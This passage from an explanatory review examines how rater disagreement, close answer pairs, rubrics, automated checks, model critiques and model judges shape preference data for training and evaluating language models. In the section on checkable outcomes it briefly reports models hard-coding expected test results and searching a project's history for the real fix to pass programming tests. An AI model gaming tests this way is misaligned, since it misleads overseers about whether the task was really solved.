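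In that model, the useful signal is proportional to the gap between the teachers multiplied by 1 − α₀², where α₀ measures how closely the student already matches the truth, with 1 being perfect. A student at 0.5 gets about four times as much signal from the same gap as a student at 0.9. This result covers only a simple classifier, but if something similar holds for language models, a strong model will learn less than a weak one from the same difference between answers.

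Geng and colleagues also paired Qwen models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations, labelling the larger model's answer as the better one. Performance after training rose with the average quality gap until the gap was about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The rise could come from clearer differences, more accurate labels or both, because the smaller model's answer is more often the better one when the gap is narrow. Even for the best dataset, GPT-4o agreed with the labels on only 80.5% of pairs.

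Relabeling the best dataset with GPT-4o gave 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size alone. Training can evidently work with a fair number of disputed labels when the average difference is large enough.

Two combinations lowered performance. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion model. During training, the 8-billion model became less likely to produce either answer, and the researchers suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour. Pairs of strong answers may therefore be harmful for reasons unrelated to raters. But the rejected answers were much better than the 8-billion model's own, which wouldn't happen if a developer sampled both answers from the model being trained.

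### A small difference with perfect labels

Geng and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that separates the effect of closeness from that of unreliable labels. They used the number of bold section headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality. A program can count headings, so every label was correct, even when two answers differed by only one heading.

| Training on a model that wrote 5.9 headings on average | Headings afterwards |
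|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Small differences are useful when the judge can see them, as the formula implies. A difference of one heading changed the model greatly when the labels were always right. The model learned nothing about headings from pairs that had the same number of them.

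The labels ranked only 3 headings above 2, but training extrapolated far beyond that. The model turned nearly every word into a heading, producing the 81 headings, which nobody wanted. If raters miss differences in accuracy but have a slight, steady preference for headings, that preference will be the consistent signal in their votes, and training could exaggerate it in the same way.

### Why researchers disagree about close pairs

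"Close" often means different things in the experiments that count against using close pairs and in the arguments for using them. Llama 3's developers discarded pairs that annotators found similar, Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by reward-model scores, and Geng and colleagues compared average quality between models. A pair can be close by one of these standards and far apart by another.

*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) deliberately used close pairs in which the answers had similar overall scores but different content. If one answer had been better by everyone's standards, a choice between them would have revealed little about personal preferences. From many answers to a prompt, the researchers selected 20 that a general-purpose reward model scored nearly equally. They grouped these by meaning, took one answer from each of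 four groups, and had GPT-4 choose between them in a knock-out tournament.

Two pairs that both split raters evenly can differ greatly in how much they reveal about what raters value. Suppose a reward model adds up points for accuracy and warmth, and one answer is more accurate by d while the other is warmer by d. If raters weigh the two qualities equally, their votes split evenly whatever the size of d. By the information formula with β = 1, each vote then carries information of 0.25d² about the difference between the two weights. That is 0.25 when d is 1, but 400 times less when d is 0.05, as with two nearly identical answers.

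An algorithm that chooses pairs for labelling can use the reward model's uncertainty, but it can't tell in advance how uncertain the raters will be. When the reward model scores two answers equally, a label's average push on the gap between the scores is p − 0.5, where p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. If 90% prefer it, the push is 0.4, eight times the push from a 55 to 45 split. The most useful pairs are therefore those on which the reward model is uncertain but the raters agree. Searching by the reward model's uncertainty finds these pairs, but also finds pairs on which the raters are uncertain too.

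Such a search also overlooks pairs that the reward model misranks by a wide margin. In Anthropic's 2022 tests, a user asked how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admitted it didn't know. In the other, it explained the Electoral College fluently but said there were 270 electors, when there are 538. Anthropic's reward model scored the second answer much higher. If it had put the wrong answer 3 points ahead, and 90% of careful raters preferred the honest one, each label would have corrected the gap by 0.85 on average. A label on a pair the reward model scored about equally could not have made as large a correction, but an algorithm looking for small gaps would never have sent this pair to a rater. Careless raters might also have preferred the wrong answer.

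Discarding close pairs also causes a problem when the reward model has to compare similar answers. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model only on pairs in which annotators found a fairly clear difference. It then used the model to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to the same prompt. These typically all came from a single model, so many must have differed only slightly, and the reward model had to judge those small differences by extrapolating from large ones. Labels on close pairs would have helped only if the annotators could see the differences, or if someone had a more reliable way to check which answer was right.

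## Ways to recover a usable signal

When raters split evenly, collecting more votes of the same kind rarely helps, so researchers have tried changing the task, the raters or the information raters have. None of these changes can create a valid preference between two outputs that do not differ. The table shows how each remedy could address the other two causes of an even split.

| Remedy | Missed differences | Disputed differences | Main cost |
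|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a text by its use | Helps if the fault gets in the way | Helps by fixing the purpose | Longer tasks that are hard to staff |
| Experts, more time, better tools | Helps | Little effect | Pay |
| Written rubrics | Help with faults the rubric covers | Help if raters read the question differently | Writing and testing the rubric |
| Tests and proofs | Help | Little effect | Only some tasks have checkable answers |
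| Critiques by a model | Help if the critique is right | Little effect | Misleading critiques |
| Model judges | Help if the judge sees more than people do | Little effect | Checking the judge |

### Judging a text by its use

After studying how crowdworkers judged GPT-3's text, Clark and colleagues advised researchers to move away from asking people how good or how human a passage seems on its own. They recommended tasks that give people a reason to care about the content. In TuringAdvice, for example, people rate whether a model's advice is helpful, and in Choose Your Own Adventure and Storium, they write stories with the help of generated text. Someone rating a paragraph for fluency may not notice that it brings back a dead character, but someone who has to continue the story probably will, because they have to fix the mistake.

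Naming a purpose can also remove some disputes about what "better" means. For the two replies about a presentation, raters who have one the next day could say which reply they would act on. Some would still prefer the blunt reply and others the warm one, but they would be answering the same question.

Using a text doesn't expose every fault. A reader could find GPT-3's article about the Methodist church useful and never learn that the history in it was wrong.

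Longer tasks are also hard to staff. In the rewriting lesson that Clark and colleagues had to abandon, fewer than 30% of crowdworkers stayed, and the rejection rate was over 50%. They suggest long-term projects with qualified, well-trained raters. They also recommend publishing all instructions and training, and asking raters for their reasons in case they aren't using the criteria the researchers intended. This advice is a sensible response to the problems in their experiments, but they did not test whether judging text by its use separates strong models better than ordinary ratings do.

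### Expertise, time and tools

Professional translators and trained writers have noticed differences that other readers missed, but expertise and time don't guarantee agreement. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed only 71% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports a similar agreement rate, 71.4%, for 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts from a pool of 16.

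Those experts agreed more in fields where they could check claims. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 in law and regulation and 0.48 in science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Taste may matter more in the arts, or the reports on those subjects may have been closer in quality. Since all the raters were experts, the figures can't show how much their expertise added.

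In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared raters with different backgrounds on the same texts. They took one yes-or-no classification, such as whether a text concerns taxes, from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, who were all doctoral students, followed the same written rules as 165 online workers. The workers agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other. Political science training may explain this, but the students also had more reason to read carefully because the study was their own.

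A better tool can help the same kind of rater find more problems. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual interface for checking large numbers of AI-written explanations. In a short, timed task, participants identified more problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool. A tool that made people more suspicious would also lead them to flag more explanations, so researchers comparing tools need to count false alarms too.

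### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with a list of points to check. Raters are less likely to overlook a wrong dose in a medical answer if they have to check the dose than if they only have to say which answer is better. Written rules can also clarify what raters are being asked to judge.

Nakamura and colleagues tested clearer rules on one of their 14 tasks, which was to decide whether a text discusses the domestic politics of a foreign adversary. With rules based on the original article, agreement among the three students was only about 0.27 (Krippendorff's alpha). They then clarified the definitions, said what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. When the students classified the same texts again, agreement rose to 0.64.

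Some of that gain could have come from familiarity, since the students wrote the new rules and had already read the texts. But the 13 language models had no memory of the first round, and most of the recent ones also agreed more with the students under the new rules. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow. Much of the original disagreement was apparently over what the question meant rather than over the texts themselves.

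Rules can also produce agreement by forcing unclear cases into a category. Nakamura and colleagues suggest marking texts that have more than one defensible answer and calculating the result both ways. In a comparison of two models, if 45 of 100 pairs clearly favour the first, 40 clearly favour the second and 15 are unclear, the first model's win rate lies between 45% and 60%. Because that range includes 50%, it doesn't show which model is better, but a rule that gave all the unclear pairs to one model would have produced a definite answer.

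A poor rubric can mislead raters. *RubricBench* (2026) had two experienced annotators compare 100 pairs of answers using two kinds of rubric. They chose the correct answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge was 83% with the human-written rubrics and 54% with its own. The annotators could presumably judge most of the pairs correctly, but Gemini's rubrics led them to focus on the wrong points. The comparison had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't show how much the good rubrics helped.

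Rubrics can also help models judge, though the gains may be modest. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts compared answers to scholarly questions and agreed with each other 84% of the time. The best model judge agreed with the experts about 71% of the time without rubrics and about 74% with them.

Once raters have judged a text on each criterion, those judgments have to be combined. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) tested a rule called Pareto dominance, under which one text beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A text that is ahead on four criteria and slightly behind on a fifth doesn't win. The paper found that combining a model's separate judgments this way lowered its agreement with people. Adding up the scores would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide how much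 accuracy counts relative to warmth, and people who disagree about which text is better would then disagree about the weights.

Clarifying a rubric helps only if it moves judges toward what people mean. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that clarifies rubrics without any human labels. Afterwards, model judges agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before. The judges could have converged on a reading of the rubric that people don't share.

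### Outcomes that can be checked

Software can check the quality of some outputs without a human reading them. A program can run tests on code, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, so the result doesn't depend on whether a rater notices a mistake.

Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly, another answers 86% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The first model alone is right on 12.6% of questions, and the second alone on 8.6%. The remaining questions, where both are right or both are wrong, don't help a reliable check tell the models apart. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the check needs about 300 questions that only one model answers correctly, or about 1,400 questions in all.

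| How the answers are judged | Questions needed for 90% power |
|---|---|
| A reliable check, with ties when both are right or both wrong | About 1,400 |
| Raters who spot every error but have to pick a winner | About 6,600 |
| Raters who spot half the errors and otherwise guess | About 26,000 |

Verification is so efficient partly because it doesn't add random preferences on questions where both models are right or both are wrong, but it also provides no preference on those questions. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) compared models on five benchmarks with known answers and found that this happened in about 58% of the pairs. Two correct proofs can still differ in clarity, and a checker that accepts both doesn't show which one a student would find easier to follow.

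Someone also has to check the answer key. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. But scientists predict that oganesson would be solid and chemically reactive, and it exists only when laboratories make a few atoms of it. Lambert concludes that once questions are hard enough, checking the key becomes the bottleneck. Formal proofs have a similar weak point, because someone has to confirm that the proven statement matches the question.

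Tests can also be too narrow. Lambert describes models that write the expected test results directly into their code, and one that searched a project's history for the real fix in 24% of its attempts at a set of programming tasks. Either way, the model can pass without solving the problem itself. Researchers can hide the history and run the tests in a separate environment, but the evaluation then takes more work to build.

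Many programs have no complete set of tests, especially if the user cares how the result looks. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site where people can run programs before choosing between them. Voters no longer have to work out from the code what a program would do, so they should miss fewer faults. The paper also reports that most model judges matched people's votes better when they were given the results of running the code. This doesn't show that running the programs made people's own preferences clearer. Testing that would require other people to vote on the same programs without running them. If both programs work, running them may also show only that they are about equally good.

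### Critiques written by a model

A critique can point out a flaw for a rater to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model trained to criticise code, which caught more bugs than people paid to review the code but also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but made fewer false reports.

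Both results concern older models, and there is little evidence from newer ones. In a feasibility study for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

The critique may have narrowed the spread by drawing everyone's attention to the same real strengths and weaknesses, or by anchoring their ratings, which the researchers raise as a concern. Four ratings of one paper are too few to tell which. But if a shared critique makes the errors in four ratings correlate at 0.8, together they provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent ratings. An error in the critique could then skew the whole panel's ratings, and the high agreement could hide it. Researchers could measure anchoring by having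 people rate the paper before and after reading the critique, then checking who changed their ratings and whether the changes were improvements.

The study also had an AI system infer ratings from the original reviewers' written comments. It inferred 6, 8, 6 and 8, so the criticism behind the lowest original score read as much milder than the score. Written reasons help find errors, but they don't always show how much weight a rater gave those errors.

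### Checking model judges against people

Language models can also replace human raters. A model judge is cheap, doesn't tire and can compare thousands of answers overnight, but researchers usually decide whether to trust it by measuring how often it agrees with people.

Scoring a model judge by how often it agrees with human raters works poorly on the pairs where a better judge would be most useful. If the raters choose at random, any judge will agree with them half the time, so one that always finds the hidden error gets the same score as one that guesses.

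In the 14-study replication by Nakamura and colleagues, measured agreement with models closely follows agreement among people. The table groups the studies by how well the three students agreed and leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest of the 13 models.

| Studies | Average agreement among students (alpha) | Agreement between students and each model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
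| Seven with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

In the harder studies, all 12 models agreed with the students at least as well as the students agreed with each other. A model can do this by being more consistent than the students, even if it isn't a better reader. Suppose 70% of careful readers would say that a text is about gun control. Two readers chosen at random will agree 58% of the time, but a model that always says yes will agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time.

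The models also disagreed with people more often on texts that divided people. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched a student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% when they did not. Nakamura and colleagues see this as a sign of ambiguity in the texts or the rules, and their experiment with clearer rules supports that for one task. But a text with a definite answer that is hard to find would also divide both people and models, so shared difficulty alone can't show whether raters dispute a difference or miss it.

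The example shows that agreement among people isn't a strict limit on a model judge's accuracy, though researchers often treat it as one. The paper on research reports describes the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound, and attributes most of the remaining error of its own 65.7% accurate system to ambiguous pairs. With that level of agreement, a perfect predictor could match a single expert's vote on 71% to 83% of pairs, depending on how the margins vary from pair to pair. If the labels were majority votes of three, the limit could be as high as 92%. The system may therefore have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

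Raw agreement rates can also hide differences between judges, because some agreement happens by chance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the expert majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.44 and 0.27. These values imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini, so Gemini probably leaned more heavily toward the side that usually won. A majority vote of three model judges scored 69.2% (±9.4 points), no better than GPT-5 alone.

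When experts disagree too much, one option is to draw no conclusion about the model judge. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested their own company's literature search tool, using Claude Sonnet 5 to check whether answers stated the required claims. Three biomedical experts labelled a sample. Where the experts had a majority view, Sonnet 5 matched it on 90% of claims. It also agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.48).

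The company had decided in advance to call the judge adequate only if the experts' agreement with one another (alpha) reached 0.80. It was 0.53, so the company gave no verdict. According to the report, a common test that compares a judge with a panel gets easier to pass as the panel disagrees more. Setting the required level of human agreement beforehand prevents a noisy panel from making a judge look good.

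### How model judges create and break ties

A model judge can miss differences between answers because of the way it reports its judgments. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so many answers to the same prompt tied. Landesberg then had it compare 7,000 pairs directly, still allowing ties.

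| | Scoring each answer | Comparing the two |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible improvement over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 had scored two answers equally but the reference labels favoured one, direct comparison nearly always produced a winner, and it was the right one 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its separate scores did not reflect. Its accuracy ranged from 66% on small gaps between answers to 94% on large ones.

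The results don't show that GPT-5 agreed better with people, because the reference labels were scores stored with the dataset and may not reflect human votes. The pairs also included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which raised the overall figures. Fewer ties are not always better, because a tie is the right verdict when two answers are equally good.

Landesberg also shows that a judge can look useful overall while being poor at choosing between answers. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get worse answers from every model, and a judge that scores those answers lower will have a good overall correlation even if it can't identify the best answer to each prompt.

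### Irrelevant cues

Model judges, like people, can be swayed by presentation when neither answer is clearly better. Remeli and Hardt studied "echo", in which a model finishes its answer and then repeats itself. They added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs and had OpenAI's o3 choose between the two answers. It picked answer A 65% of the time without the added text, 29% when the text was added to A, and 81% when it was added to B. Among pairs with only one correct answer, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

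Repetition may have the same weight everywhere and matter less when the answers differ greatly in correctness. The researchers conclude instead that the judge relies on correctness when it can and on repetition otherwise, but the two-term model of votes introduced earlier predicts nearly the same result without such a switch. If repetition always has the effect it had in these 500 pairs, and the judge picks the correct answer 95% of the time, moving the repetition from one answer to the other should change its choice by only about 13 points. The measured change was 7 points, with an interval that includes 13.

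These cues distorted rankings surprisingly little. On four of the five benchmarks, a ranking built from comparisons by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, ordered only 6–9% of model pairs differently from their true accuracy. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own developer's models barely changed this. Models that repeat themselves also tend to be wrong more often, so repetition is a rough sign of lower quality.

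Comparisons can help even when the judge can't do the task. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, gpt-oss-20b was right only 4.9% of the time. When it marked each answer as right or wrong, it put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order. When it compared answers instead, that fell to 20%, against 50% for random ordering. This is useful for sorting a varied field of models, but the error rate is high for choosing between the best two. The error rate could also rise if developers trained models to win the comparisons, since a model can learn to stop repeating itself without learning more facts.

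### Judges on answers of similar quality

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested automatic scores on open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs. They then compared the human averages with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. (For the 56, the score was how predictable the model found the answer.)

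Automatic scores followed human ratings less closely among answers that people had rated similarly and among answers on which people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models are poorly calibrated for such answers. They suggest that reward models give different scores to answers that people value equally, so that training favours one for no good reason.

A lower correlation is weak evidence that reward models invent differences, because correlations fall whenever the range of quality narrows. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. If quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though the judge's errors are the same size. Correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so to show that reward models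 invent differences, researchers would have to compare the gaps in the models' scores with the gaps in human scores.

Choosing a new judge won't help if the answers are nearly the same, and Jiang and colleagues found that they often are. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models, and compared them using numerical summaries of their meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, while unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in most of their answers.

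Two answers can have similar meanings and still differ in accuracy or style, so these figures don't prove that the answers were equally good. But a developer who wants informative votes on such requests may need more varied answers rather than better raters. Even when the models picked words using a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, so Jiang and colleagues recommend changing how models are trained as well.
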